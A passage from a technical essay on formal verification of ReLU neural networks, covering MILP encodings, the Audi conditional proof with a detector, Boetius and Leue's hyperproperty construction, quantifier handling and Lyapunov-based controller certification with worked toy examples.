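- r ≤ u·δ
- r ≤ s − l·(1 − δ)

If δ = 1, the last constraint becomes r ≤ s. Together with r ≥ s, this forces r = s, and since r ≥ 0, s can't be negative. If δ = 0, the third constraint becomes r ≤ 0, so r = 0, and since r ≥ s, s can't be positive. Either way, r = max(0, s). *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that this equivalence is exact and extends to whole networks, provided all the bounds are valid. If a bound is too tight, the program leaves out real behaviour of the network, and the solver may "prove" something false.

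The Audi study cites *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017) for its encoding. That paper uses a single large constant M in place of both bounds, which is why people call this a big-M encoding. *SART* (2026) still uses one M per neuron. The version above, with separate bounds, comes from *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017).

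The size of the bounds matters because a MILP solver begins by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxed problem is an ordinary linear program, which is quick to solve but allows outputs that the ReLU can't produce. With l = −1 and u = 2, the relaxed constraints allow r to reach 2/3 when s = 0, although the true output is 0. With M = 100 in place of both bounds, r could reach 50.

Good bounds can also remove binaries. If s can never be negative, the ReLU is always on and r = s. If s can never be positive, r = 0. Only the remaining neurons, known as unstable, need a δ. On a digit classifier trained to be robust, Tjeng and colleagues found that solving took 0.08 seconds on average with bounds computed for the small region around each image, but 56 seconds with bounds computed for all possible images. A property like "the road bends right" concerns many different images, so it can't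 use bounds computed around a single one. Starting at a late layer with recorded ranges also gives narrow bounds, and it leaves fewer neurons to encode. This is still necessary with recent solvers, because with hundreds of unstable neurons, even the commercial solver Gurobi generally gives inaccurate bounds, according to *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025).

### "Yes" and "dangerous" as linear constraints

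The rest of the query needs no new encoding techniques. If the detector has one score for "yes" and one for "no", it fires when the "yes" score is at least as large as the "no" score, which is a linear inequality. Many classifiers end in a softmax, a nonlinear function that turns scores into probabilities. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess show that the encoding can omit the softmax when a property only compares probabilities. For example, "yes" is at least nine times as probable as "no" exactly when its score is higher by at least ln 9, or about 2.2.

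The Audi study defines a dangerous output as one that satisfies a list of linear inequalities. For example, if the waypoint's horizontal position runs from 0 at the left edge of the image to 1 at the right, "far left" might mean at most 0.1, and "straight ahead" might mean at least 0.45 and at most 0.55. The late layers of Audi's network can also be encoded in an integer program, because they contain only ReLUs and batch normalisation, which after training multiplies and shifts values by fixed amounts.

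The complete program contains the recorded ranges at layer l, the constraints for t and h, one inequality for "yes" and a few for "dangerous". If the solver shows that no solution exists, it has proved the property under the condition that the monitor checks.

### The toy property as an integer program

The toy controller and detector have three ReLUs, so they need three binaries. Over the unit square, the first sum ranges from −1 to 2 and the other two range from −1 to 1. A MILP solver can also minimise a quantity instead of only looking for a solution, so the program asks for the smallest f at which the detector fires:

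| Part | Constraints |
| --- | --- |
| Goal | minimise f = r1 − r2 |
| Input region | 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 |
| Controller, s1 = 2·x1 + x2 − 1 | r1 ≥ 0, r1 ≥ s1, r1 ≤ 2·δ1, r1 ≤ s1 + 1 − δ1 |
| Controller, s2 = x1 − x2 | r2 ≥ 0, r2 ≥ s2, r2 ≤ δ2, r2 ≤ s2 + 1 − δ2 |
| Detector, s3 = x1 + x2 − 1 | r3 ≥ 0, r3 ≥ s3, r3 ≤ δ3, r3 ≤ s3 + 1 − δ3 |
| Detector fires | r3 ≥ 0.5 |
| Binaries | δ1, δ2 and δ3 are each 0 or 1 |

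A solver could proceed as follows:

1. It relaxes all three binaries and gets a minimum of 0. The true minimum can't be lower, but this doesn't yet prove f ≥ 0.9.
2. It tries both values of δ3. With δ3 = 0, r3 must be 0, which contradicts r3 ≥ 0.5. With δ3 = 1, x1 + x2 must be at least 1.5, and the relaxed minimum rises to 0.75.
3. It tries both values of δ2. With δ2 = 0 the minimum is 1.0, at (0.5, 1). With δ2 = 1 it is also 1.0, at (1, 0.5).

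The smallest value of f is therefore 1.0, matching the hand calculation. The solver never has to split on δ1, because minimising f pushes r1 down to its lowest allowed value, which is already max(0, s1). This minimum also means that the property holds for every braking threshold up to 1.0 and fails for every threshold above it.

The same program can illustrate a proof from a late layer. Suppose x1 and x2 are two neurons at layer l that each ranged from 0 to 1 on the training images. With a braking threshold of 1.1, the solver finds the counterexample (1, 0.5). Now suppose the two neurons never differed by more than 0.2 on those images. Adding −0.2 ≤ x2 − x1 ≤ 0.2 to the program raises the minimum to 1.15, at (0.65, 0.85) and (0.85, 0.65), so the property holds conditionally at 1.1. If an image on the road produced (1, 0.5), the monitor would issue a warning.

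### What the Audi study proved

The training data came from one segment of the German A9 motorway, in varying weather and with the car in different lanes. Using ranges from these data, the solver proved that the network can't suggest steering to the far left when the road bends right. The proof is conditional on those ranges and relies on the detector to recognise right bends.

The researchers could not prove that the network never suggests going straight ahead when the road bends right. They suspect that the network itself is the main reason, which is plausible, since a gentle bend and a straight road need similar waypoints. But the proof may also have failed because S̃ contains features that no real image produces, or because the detector fires on some straight roads. A counterexample from a late layer is a list of neuron values, not a picture, so an engineer can't look at it to find out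 which network is wrong, as with the stop sign.

The paper does not report the detector's accuracy, the number of binary variables or the solving times. It shows that the method can prove a property of an industrial network, but not how much effort the proof took or how close the harder property came to being proved.

### Information that late layers discard

For some conditions, the researchers could not train a usable detector. A detector that used the late layers to identify traffic in adjacent lanes did little better than chance. They explain this with information-bottleneck theory, according to which a network gradually discards information that its output doesn't need.

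That theory is disputed. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, review studies that disagree about whether ReLU networks compress information during training, and note that the results depend heavily on how researchers estimate information. Their own measurements support a loss of information in late layers. In nine image classifiers, they tested how well a simple decoder can reconstruct a layer's input from its output. Among layers that read more than one position at a time, the decoder recovered nearly all the variation at the first layer of seven of the networks, but only 10% to 40% at the last.

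Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, ran experiments closer to the Audi case. They trained classifiers on one set of image categories, then trained simple detectors for other categories on the features of each layer. In most experiments, the detectors worked best on features from the middle of the network, just before a long run of layers that compress them. Networks trained to distinguish fewer categories had longer runs of compressing layers and did worse on the new categories. A network that outputs only a waypoint and an orientation may well behave similarly, though these experiments used only classifiers.

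The detector may have failed because layer l contains no information about a car in the next lane. If so, the waypoint can't depend on that car either, and the network could only meet a requirement to stay out of an occupied lane by also staying out when the lane is empty. However, one failed detector doesn't prove that the information is missing, since a larger detector or more data might have found it.

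Moving the detector to an earlier layer would give it more information, but every extra layer adds neurons to the query. The choice of layer therefore affects both which properties engineers can state and which the solver can prove or disprove.

### The images that the proof misses

Both lemmas assume a perfect detector. The researchers require it to classify every training image correctly, and then assume that it is also correct on all other inputs. They know that real detectors make mistakes, so they divide all images into four groups by what the detector outputs and what the road really does. The numbers in this table are invented, but the symbols are those of the paper:

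| | Road bends right | Road does not bend right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detector fires | α = 0.19 | β = 0.03 |
| Detector does not fire | γ = 0.01 | 1 − α − β − γ = 0.77 |

The proof covers the first row, including the false alarms in β, but not the images in γ, where the road bends right and the detector doesn't fire.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ (99% in this example), provided the network's output is safe on any training image that the detector misses. The figure is conservative in one respect, because the network may handle many of the missed images correctly.

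γ can still mislead, because it is a share of all images, not just the relevant ones. In the table, the road bends right in 20% of images and the detector misses one in twenty of those, so γ is only about 0.01. The difference is greater for rare conditions. If a child is on the road in one image out of 10,000, a detector that never fires has a γ of 0.0001. The guarantee would then hold with probability 99.99%, although the proof covers no image of a child. Engineers should therefore also report γ / (α + γ), the share of relevant images that the detector misses.

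Estimating γ requires labelled images that were not used in training. If 3,000 independent images contain no miss, γ is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. But consecutive video frames are far from independent, and images from one stretch of motorway provide little evidence about misses on a mountain road.

### A blind spot in the shared layers

The Audi detector shares layers with the network it checks, so it lacks much of the independence that Xie and colleagues recommend. Suppose that glare on a wet road makes a right bend produce the same values at layer l as a straight road. The network then outputs waypoints for driving straight, and the detector doesn't fire. The solver can't find this failure because both branches receive the same wrong features. The proof covers only whether the late layers use the features properly.

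The monitor has the same weakness. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to use its features to detect dogs as unfamiliar. A standard method scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance, because the classifier had never learned what distinguishes dogs from cats. An unfamiliar image can therefore produce ordinary features and pass the monitor. The theorem still holds for such an image, but it doesn't constrain the output if the detector wrongly stays off.

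Other kinds of monitor don't reliably solve this. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 monitors on a digit classifier and found that none was good at everything. The one best at spotting added noise was among the worst at spotting inverted colours.

A separately trained detector could detect the bend that the shared layers miss, but the solver would then have to handle both networks starting from the pixels. An exact solver is unlikely to finish on a network with millions of neurons. Connecting the late features of two separately trained models through a learned map would keep the query small, though the map can be wrong too. With shared layers, the independent evidence has to come from people who label new images. If the test set includes wet roads with glare, the missed bends will show up in γ.

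## Boetius and Leue's construction: implications and quantifiers as network layers

Xie and colleagues and the Audi researchers stated each property as extra constraints alongside the networks. But many verifiers accept only one computation graph, a box of inputs (a lower and an upper limit for each input) and a single test, "output ≥ 0". Boetius and Leue (2023) show in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* that this form is enough for a large class of properties, including ones that compare several runs of a network. They turn the property into layers, place some before the checked network and the rest after it, and give the verifier the combined graph.

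### One network in front, one behind

The first auxiliary network, net_In, takes a point w from a box W and computes v inputs for the checked network N. A separate copy of N then runs on each of these inputs. The second auxiliary network, net_Sat, receives all the inputs and outputs and computes a satisfaction function, which is a function whose value is at least zero exactly when the property holds for them.

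In symbols, a property consists of a set X of input tuples and a set Y of acceptable combinations of inputs and outputs:

X = { net_In(w) : w in W }

Y = { (x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᵛ⁾, y⁽¹⁾, …, y⁽ᵛ⁾) : net_Sat(x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᵛ⁾, y⁽¹⁾, …, y⁽ᵛ⁾) ≥ 0 }

The network N satisfies the property if, for every tuple in X, the inputs together with N's outputs on them lie in Y. Because such a property relates several runs to each other, it is called a hyperproperty. Theorem 1 reduces it to an ordinary property of one larger network:

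N′(w) = net_Sat(x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᵛ⁾, N(x⁽¹⁾), …, N(x⁽ᵛ⁾)), where (x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᵛ⁾) = net_In(w)

N satisfies the hyperproperty exactly when N′(w) ≥ 0 for every w in W. The proof only substitutes definitions. If the verifier finds a w with N′(w) < 0, running net_In on that w gives the inputs that violate the property. The construction is the self-composition that Barthe and colleagues used for programs, with copies of the network in place of copies of the program.

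Boetius and Leue set the weights of the two auxiliary networks by hand, rather than training them, so that the networks express the two sets exactly. They call this central to the definition. If net_In missed some tuples, a proof would not cover them, and if it produced extra ones, the verifier could return counterexamples irrelevant to the property.

The stop-sign property needs only one input, so net_In passes the image on unchanged. The detector g can go inside net_Sat, which receives both the image and the controller's output. The definition allows any neural network as net_Sat, so it can include g even though g is trained and the rest of net_Sat is not.

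### Monotonicity as a worked case

Suppose the toy controller should never brake less just because the red patch looks more octagonal. Then f must not fall when x2 rises and x1 stays the same. A verifier has to compare pairs of inputs (a, b) and (a, c) with b ≤ c, but the condition b ≤ c describes a triangle, and the verifier accepts only boxes. The solution is to let a, b and c be any numbers between 0 and 1, and have net_In sort the last two:

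x⁽¹⁾ = (a, min(b, c)) and x⁽²⁾ = (a, max(b, c))

The points in the cube map to exactly the correctly ordered pairs. The satisfaction function is f(x⁽²⁾) − f(x⁽¹⁾). It is never negative here, because raising x2 can only increase the controller's first ReLU and decrease the second, which f subtracts.

The same check fails for x1. With the values of x1 sorted and x2 = 0 in both inputs, the verifier can compare (0, 0) with (0.5, 0), where f falls from 0 to −0.5. This means that the controller brakes less when there is more red and the shape is unchanged.

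Boetius and Leue's printed definition of monotonicity is different, and probably not what they meant. Their net_In sorts the chosen input but lets all the other inputs differ between the two points. If two points have the same value of the chosen input, they count as a pair in either order, so neither output may be larger and the two must be equal. Taken literally, the definition therefore holds only for networks whose output depends on no input except the chosen one. The toy controller fails this version for x2 because f drops from 1.0 at (1, 0.5) to 0.5 at (0.5, 0.5), although x2 is the same at both points. Using one shared a, as above, restores the usual meaning and reduces the number of free inputs from 2n to n + 1 for a network with n inputs.

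### Other comparisons, and the price of copies

For global robustness, net_In takes a point x and a small change τ, adds them, and clips the result to the allowed range. Boetius and Leue give two versions of the property, both from earlier work. One limits how much any score may change between x and the clipped point, and the other lets the network output an extra class that means "not robust here". Simply requiring both points to receive the same label would be too strict, because only a classifier that gives every input the same label could satisfy it. Any other classifier has two close points on opposite sides of a boundary between labels.

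net_Sat needs the inputs as well as the outputs to express properties such as Lipschitz continuity, which requires two outputs to differ by at most K times the distance between their inputs. The satisfaction function for this property is K·d(x⁽¹⁾, x⁽²⁾) − d(y⁽¹⁾, y⁽²⁾), where d is the largest difference in any coordinate.

The construction uses at least two copies of the checked network. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024) write in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* that each extra copy can increase the solving time exponentially. Their compiler, part of the Vehicle tool, therefore looks for copies whose inputs must be equal and keeps only one. They also criticise merging the copies into one file, because the solver can then no longer share information between them.

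Boetius and Leue prove that the translation is correct but report no experiments and leave its speed to future work. They name α,β-CROWN as a promising verifier because it already accepted general computation graphs. They are optimistic because specialised tools had recently verified global robustness and fairness, but they say that their construction does not remove the need for such tools. A later paper, *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, implemented self-composition on top of Marabou. It covers global robustness and fairness, and it approximates the softmax so that the properties can refer to the network's confidence.

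### "And", "or" and "if" as arithmetic

*SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) used an earlier satisfaction function to find and remove errors in networks that give collision-avoidance advice to aircraft. One requirement is that the score y1 for "clear of conflict" is never the highest when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The satisfaction function for this requirement is max(y2, …, y5) − y1, which is negative exactly when y1 is strictly the highest. A formula is only true or false, but this function also gives the distance from a violation, so an ordinary optimiser can search for counterexamples by minimising it. *SpecRepair* still runs a verifier at the end.

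Larger formulas follow from a few rules. Let condition A mean a ≥ 0 and condition B mean b ≥ 0.

- "A and B" becomes min(a, b), because the smaller of two numbers is at least zero only if both are.
- "A or B" becomes max(a, b), because the larger is at least zero as soon as one of them is.
- "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so it becomes max(−a, b).

The last rule has a flaw at a = 0, discussed below. The rules can be nested to any depth. For example, "the car brakes if and only if the detector fires" is two implications joined by "and":

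min( max(0.5 − g, f − 0.9), max(0.9 − f, g − 0.5) )

At (0.7, 0.7), g = 0.4 and f = 1.1, so the first part is 0.2 and the second is −0.1. The result of −0.1 correctly indicates that the toy controller brakes there without a detection.

Networks don't usually contain min and max, but a ReLU can produce both:

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b)

min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)

If a is larger than b, the ReLU outputs the difference a − b. Adding it to b gives a, and subtracting it from a gives b. If a is not larger, the ReLU outputs zero, so the formulas return b and a. Both formulas are exact, so a verifier that handles ReLUs needs no new operation.

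For the stop-sign property, the satisfaction function and its ReLU form are

s = max(0.5 − g, f − 0.9) = f − 0.9 + ReLU(1.4 − g − f)

One more ReLU, in addition to the three in the toy networks, is all it takes to turn the property into a single output. A bound-propagation tool can then pass bounds through this graph as through any other. The values at the points from the first section are:

| Input (x1, x2) | 0.5 − g | f − 0.9 | s |
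| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | −0.9 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | −1.4 | 0.5 |
| (0.2, 1) | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (0.5, 1) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (1, 1) | −0.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The minimum of s on the square is 1/30, lower than any of these values. It occurs at (7/15, 1) and (1, 7/15), where the detector is 1/30 short of firing and the controller is 1/30 above its braking threshold. Because the minimum is positive, the property holds. The minimum differs from the braking margin of 0.1 found earlier because s combines quantities on two different scales.

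Earlier papers also built formulas into layers. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, add linear and max-pooling layers to a single network, so that a property with several "or"s needs only one query. Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties*, apply the same rules over time. They unroll a controller and a model of its surroundings for a fixed number of steps, then translate "always" into a minimum over the steps and "eventually" into a maximum. They compute each minimum or maximum by comparing the steps in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, which keeps its depth logarithmic in the number of steps. They note that "neural network" is a bit of a misnomer for the result, since no learning is involved.

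### What goes wrong at exactly 0.5

The negation of "g ≥ 0.5" is the strict inequality "g < 0.5", but the term 0.5 − g in the satisfaction function tests "g ≤ 0.5". When g = 0.5, the detector fires and 0.5 − g is zero, so s ≥ 0 holds whatever the controller does.

This usually doesn't affect the verdict. For example, in the false version of the toy property, with a braking threshold of 1.1, s is 0 at the counterexample (1, 0.5), so the test passes there. But at (1, 0.52) the detector's output is 0.52, f is 1.04 and s is −0.02, so the verifier still finds that the property fails. In general, if the controller's output is below its threshold at a boundary point, it stays below the threshold at all points close enough, and one of them usually has a slightly higher g.

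The exception is a point where g can't go any higher. Suppose the toy detector fires only at g ≥ 1 and the braking threshold is 2.5. The detector then fires at a single point, (1, 1), where f is 2, so the property is false. The satisfaction function is max(1 − g, f − 2.5). Since g never exceeds 1 on the square, the first term is never negative, and a verifier would correctly prove s ≥ 0 everywhere, but this wouldn't prove the stop-sign property. A real detector could have the same problem if its output has a plateau exactly at the firing threshold, and ReLU networks often have flat regions.

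A different formula can't remove the flaw. A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so if s ≥ 0 at a sequence of points that approach a limit, s ≥ 0 at the limit too. With f = 0, however, the implication is true for g = 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, but false for g = 0.5, so no continuous function of g and f can be an exact satisfaction function for it. Boetius and Leue can guarantee exactness because their formulas use only "≥" joined by "and" and "or".

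The repair is to require slightly more than the property asks for. Choose a small positive margin η and test

max(0.5 − η − g, f − 0.9) ≥ 0

If this holds for an input with g ≥ 0.5, the first term is at most −η, so the second must be at least zero and the car brakes, which makes the test sound again. With η = 0.01, the function in the false example above equals −0.01 at (1, 1), so the verifier finds the counterexample.

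In exchange, the controller must now brake whenever g is above 0.5 − η, which some correct controllers don't do. With a braking threshold of 0.9, the toy controller passes for every η up to 0.05. With a threshold of 1.0, the original property is still true, but the test fails for every positive η. For example, at (0.5 − η/2, 1) the detector's output is 0.5 − η/2 and the controller's is 1 − η, so both terms are negative. η should be larger than the verifier's numerical tolerance and small compared with differences in g that matter.

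One can also avoid the problem by counting s = 0 as a violation, as Bunel and colleagues do. A proof then shows that s > 0 everywhere, which is sound without η, but a property that holds will fail if s is exactly 0 anywhere. Rounding can make more true properties fail. In their tests on collision-detection problems, the integer programs that stopped at the first solution with s = 0 sometimes returned false counterexamples, because the large constants in the ReLU encoding allowed slightly invalid solutions. The version that continued until it had minimised s got every problem right.

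The SMT formula for the toy property didn't have this problem, because it contained the constraints g ≥ 0.5 and f < 0.9 directly. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes a solver that doesn't support strict inequalities and remarks that most verification problems don't need them. This is reasonable when the solver is given the negated property, because replacing f < 0.9 with f ≤ 0.9 can at worst produce a false counterexample where f is exactly 0.9. In a satisfaction function, however, treating strict and non-strict inequalities as interchangeable can produce a false proof.

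### Quantifiers that fit into one query

Every property so far has implicitly begun with "for all x", which the verifier checks by searching for a counterexample. Daggitt and colleagues built a compiler that automates this step. It negates the statement that follows "for all", compiles the result as "there exists", and records that a solution means the original statement is false. A specification that joins several such statements becomes a tree of queries. For the aircraft networks, the compiler turned the ten standard properties into 42 queries in about half a second.

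An outer "there exists" needs the same search, except that a solution proves the property instead of refuting it. To check that a detector fires on at least one input, an engineer can use the verifier to look for a counterexample to the claim that g never exceeds 0.5.

Several "for all"s in a row only make the input longer. "For all x and for all x′" is a search over one vector that contains both, which is why monotonicity of the toy controller needed a cube instead of a square. Software verification has the same easy case. In *Verifying Hyperliveness*, Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020) note that for properties with only universal quantifiers over runs, checking the self-composed system is in the same complexity class as checking an ordinary property of one run.

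If a quantifier ranges over a short list, no search is necessary. "For every item" is a long "and", so it becomes a minimum, and "for some item" is a long "or", so it becomes a maximum. Boetius and Leue need both for fairness, the comparison of people who differ only in a sensitive attribute: some class must win for every value of the attribute. Their net_In produces one input per value, and the satisfaction function is

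max over classes j of ( min over attribute values k and classes i of ( score of j for k − score of i for k ) )

Suppose a lender's network has two classes, "approve" and "refuse", and gives them scores of 3 and 1 for an applicant from one group. When only the group is changed, the scores are 2 and 2.5. The score for "approve" is 2 higher than the score for "refuse" in the first case and 0.5 lower in the second, so its minimum margin is −0.5. The minimum margin for "refuse" is −2. The maximum of these two minimums is −0.5, so the property fails.

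In the formula as printed, i also runs over j itself, which contributes a difference of zero. The function therefore never rises above zero, even when one class wins clearly, so a verifier whose bounds are slightly loose can't prove that the property holds. Leaving out i = j lets the function rise above zero without changing the formula's meaning. Ties also pass the test. If the second applicant's scores were 2 and 2, the test would pass even if the program resolved ties as "refuse".

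A list of inputs requires one copy of the network per item, which is practical for an attribute with four values but hardly for one with thousands. Listing classes adds only a few ReLUs, because the network already outputs the class scores.

### "There exists" in the "if" part

A quantifier inside an implication can often move to the front. Consider the requirement "If the detector would fire on some slightly redder version of the image, the car brakes." Written out for the toy networks, with the amount of extra red z between 0 and 0.1, it is

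for all x: ( there exists z with g(x1 + z, x2) ≥ 0.5 ) → f(x1, x2) ≥ 0.9

A counterexample is an image without braking for which such a z exists. The verifier can search for the image and for z at the same time, so the requirement is equivalent to

for all x and for all z: g(x1 + z, x2) ≥ 0.5 → f(x1, x2) ≥ 0.9

The "there exists" has become a "for all" because it was in the "if" part, which an implication negates. This step is valid only because z doesn't appear in the "then" part. The toy controller fails this stronger requirement. At (0.4, 1) with z = 0.1, the detector outputs 0.5, while f is 0.8. The largest limit on z for which the property holds is 0.05.

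A "for all" in the "if" part becomes a "there exists" when it is moved outside the implication. "If the detector fires on every slightly redder version, the car brakes" holds if each image has at least one z that makes the implication true, which is much harder to check.

### "There exists" in the "then" part

Properties such as "Whenever the detector fires, some safe manoeuvre exists" have the form "for all x there exists z". A counterexample is an x for which every z fails. To confirm a candidate x, the verifier would have to search through all z, so a single search for one vector of numbers is not enough. Daggitt and colleagues' compiler accepts a "there exists" inside another "there exists", but returns an error if a "for all" appears inside a "there exists". They call this restriction unavoidable with current solvers, because both the solvers and VNN-LIB support only satisfiability queries.

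The difficulty comes from the problem itself as well as from gaps in the software. For ReLU networks, formulas with only "there exists" are NP-complete and formulas with only "for all" are coNP-complete, according to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)*. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) places problems with a change of quantifier at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes with NP and coNP at its first level. These problems have no known fast method, even with a machine that instantly answers every ordinary verification query. They remain decidable for ReLU networks because they can still be written in linear arithmetic.

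The usual way out is to choose z in advance, as a function of x. Instead of proving that some z exists, the verifier proves that a particular function h gives one:

for all x: A(x) → B(x, h(x))

If h is a ReLU network or a simple formula, it becomes part of the merged graph, and the result is again an ordinary query. The method is sound because h(x) is the z that the property requires, but it is incomplete because the proof can fail for one h and succeed for another.

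An example property for the toy controller is that for every amount of red x1 of at least 0.5, there is some value of x2 at which the car brakes. Choosing h(x1) = x1 gives f = 3·x1 − 1, which is only 0.5 at x1 = 0.5, so the query returns a counterexample. This counterexample does not disprove the property, because choosing h(x1) = 1 gives f = 2·x1, which is at least 1, and the verifier then proves the property.

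Sometimes no single network can serve as h. Suppose an obstacle is at position p between −1 and 1, the car can move to any position z in the same range, and it must stay at least 1 away from the obstacle. A safe z always exists. For an obstacle just to the right of the centre, the car must go almost fully left, and for one just to the left, almost fully right. Any correct h therefore has to jump at p = 0, which a continuous function can't do. The remedy is to offer two candidates, z = 1 and z = −1, and require that at least one is safe. By the rule for "or", the satisfaction function is

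max( |1 − p|, |−1 − p| ) − 1 = |p|

This is never negative, so the property holds. Each additional candidate requires another copy of the network that evaluates it, but can only make the proof easier to obtain.

Coenen and colleagues use the same idea for systems that run forever, and describe it as a game. One player builds a run step by step, and the other must answer with a matching run. The property holds if the second player has a winning strategy, and if a user supplies that strategy, only a universal property is left to check. The method is incomplete there for a different reason. The second player must move without knowing the first player's future moves, even though the property lets the matching run depend on all of them. They add variables that reveal some of the future. *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (2025) still describes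 the strategy method as incomplete but needing less computation, and complete methods as infeasible in practice. An h that reads the whole input x does not have this limitation, so with networks the difficulty is finding a suitable h.

Engineers can train h like any other network, and they don't need to trust it, because the verifier checks its answer on every input. A bad h can only make the proof fail, unlike a bad detector, which can make a proof worthless.

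## Controllers with Lyapunov functions: bound propagation over a merged graph

Boetius and Leue did not test α,β-CROWN on their merged graphs. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, used it on a closely related problem, where the "if" part of an implication can be a network's output. They trained controllers for a pendulum, a vehicle and a drone, then proved that each one steers its system to the desired state from every starting state in a known region.

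### A certificate in the detector's place

Take a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. Its state x consists of an angle and an angular velocity, both zero at the target. At each time step the controller π reads the state and chooses a torque, and a model of the physics, p, gives the next state:

x′ = p(x, π(x))

Control theorists prove that the pendulum settles by using a Lyapunov function V, which behaves like energy. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and shrinks by at least a fixed fraction κ at every step. V therefore tends to zero, and the state approaches the target.

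A weak motor can't rescue the pendulum from every state, so the condition may hold only near the target. Yang and colleagues choose a box B of states around the target and a level ρ, and require

for all x in B: V(x) < ρ → ( V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) and x′ is in B )

If a state in B has V below ρ, the next state is also in B and has V below ρ. The implication therefore applies again at every later step, so a query about a single step gives a guarantee for runs of any length. The states in B with V below ρ are a certified part of the region of attraction, the set of all states from which the system settles at the target.

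V has the same place in the formula as the stop-sign detector, because V(x) < ρ selects the inputs on which the controller has to act correctly. Unlike the detector, V is a certificate and doesn't have to match any fact about the world. Any function that meets the conditions proves that the system settles. A badly trained V can only make the proof fail or cover a tiny region, but p does have to match the world.

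The query doesn't need to check that V is positive, because Yang and colleagues build this into its formula. In one version,

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x\*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(x − x\*)‖₁

where φ is a trained network, x\* the target, R a trained matrix, I the identity matrix and ε a small positive number. The first term is never negative, and the second is zero only at x\*. In the other version, V is a quadratic formula without a network.

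Earlier methods had no antecedent. They required V to shrink everywhere in B and then certified the largest region of the form "V below some level" that fits inside B. This can leave out points that the implication can certify. Suppose x′ = 0.9·x, B is the square from −1 to 1 in both directions, and V is the squared distance from the origin. Every point of the square moves straight towards the origin, and the implication can certify them all. The earlier methods certify only the largest disc that fits, about 79% of the area. For the drone, the earlier condition was false. A search during training always found counterexamples.

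### One graph with two copies of V

The merged graph has a single input x, which goes to the controller, the physics model and a copy of V. The controller's output also goes to the physics model, which computes x′. A second copy of V reads x′. The two copies have the same weights but different inputs, so a compiler can't merge them into one. A last node computes

F = V(x′) − (1 − κ)·V(x)

The implication then becomes a disjunction, an "or" between two alternatives:

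( F ≤ 0 and x′ is in B ) or V(x) ≥ ρ

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that the property needs this form because the verifier accepts only boxes as input regions, while the set where V(x) < ρ usually has a curved or irregular boundary. The query therefore runs over the surrounding box B, and the "or" exempts states outside the set. Other certificates fit the same pattern. For example, a barrier function h is at least zero on the safe states, and its condition is "h(x) < 0, or the system stays safe".

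α,β-CROWN takes a property as several clauses joined by "and", each of which is a list of alternatives joined by "or". The "and" inside the first alternative therefore has to move outwards. For the pendulum, B has two upper and two lower limits, which gives five clauses. One is "F ≤ 0 or V(x) ≥ ρ", and the other four have the form "x′ respects this limit, or V(x) ≥ ρ". The verifier proves each clause separately.

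In a harder version of the problem, called output feedback, the controller receives only sensor readings, such as six distances from a lidar, instead of the full state. A third network, the observer, estimates the state from these readings. The query's input then consists of the true state and the observer's error, which doubles its length. The graph contains the controller, the observer, the physics and both copies of V.

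### Linear bounds on a graph with branches

The toy controller shows how bounds pass through such a graph. Take the box where x1 and x2 both lie between 0.5 and 1, the smallest box that contains the triangle where the detector fires. The simplest method passes an interval through each node:

- The first ReLU's argument, 2·x1 + x2 − 1, lies between 0.5 and 2, so its output is at least 0.5.
- The second ReLU's argument, x1 − x2, lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so its output is at most 0.5.

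The controller subtracts the second output from the first, so f ≥ 0. The true minimum on this box is 0.5. The interval bound is lower because it combines the first ReLU's value at (0.5, 0.5) with the second ReLU's value at a different input, (1, 0.5).

Linear bound propagation avoids part of this loss by keeping each bound as a formula in the inputs for as long as possible. It starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each node with a linear bound in terms of the nodes that feed it. Affine nodes need no approximation. For a ReLU whose argument s lies between a negative l and a positive u, the upper bound is the line u·(s − l)/(u − l), and the lower bound is α·s for any slope α from 0 to 1. α,β-CROWN tunes these slopes by gradient ascent to maximize the final bound.

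For the toy controller, the steps are:

1. The output is f = r1 − r2, where r1 and r2 are the ReLU outputs. A lower bound on f needs a lower bound on r1 and an upper bound on r2.
2. The first ReLU is on throughout the box, so r1 = 2·x1 + x2 − 1 exactly. For the second, l = −0.5 and u = 0.5, so r2 ≤ 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 0.25.
3. Substituting both gives f ≥ 1.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 1.25.
4. The smallest value of this formula on the box is at (0.5, 0.5), where it is 0.25.

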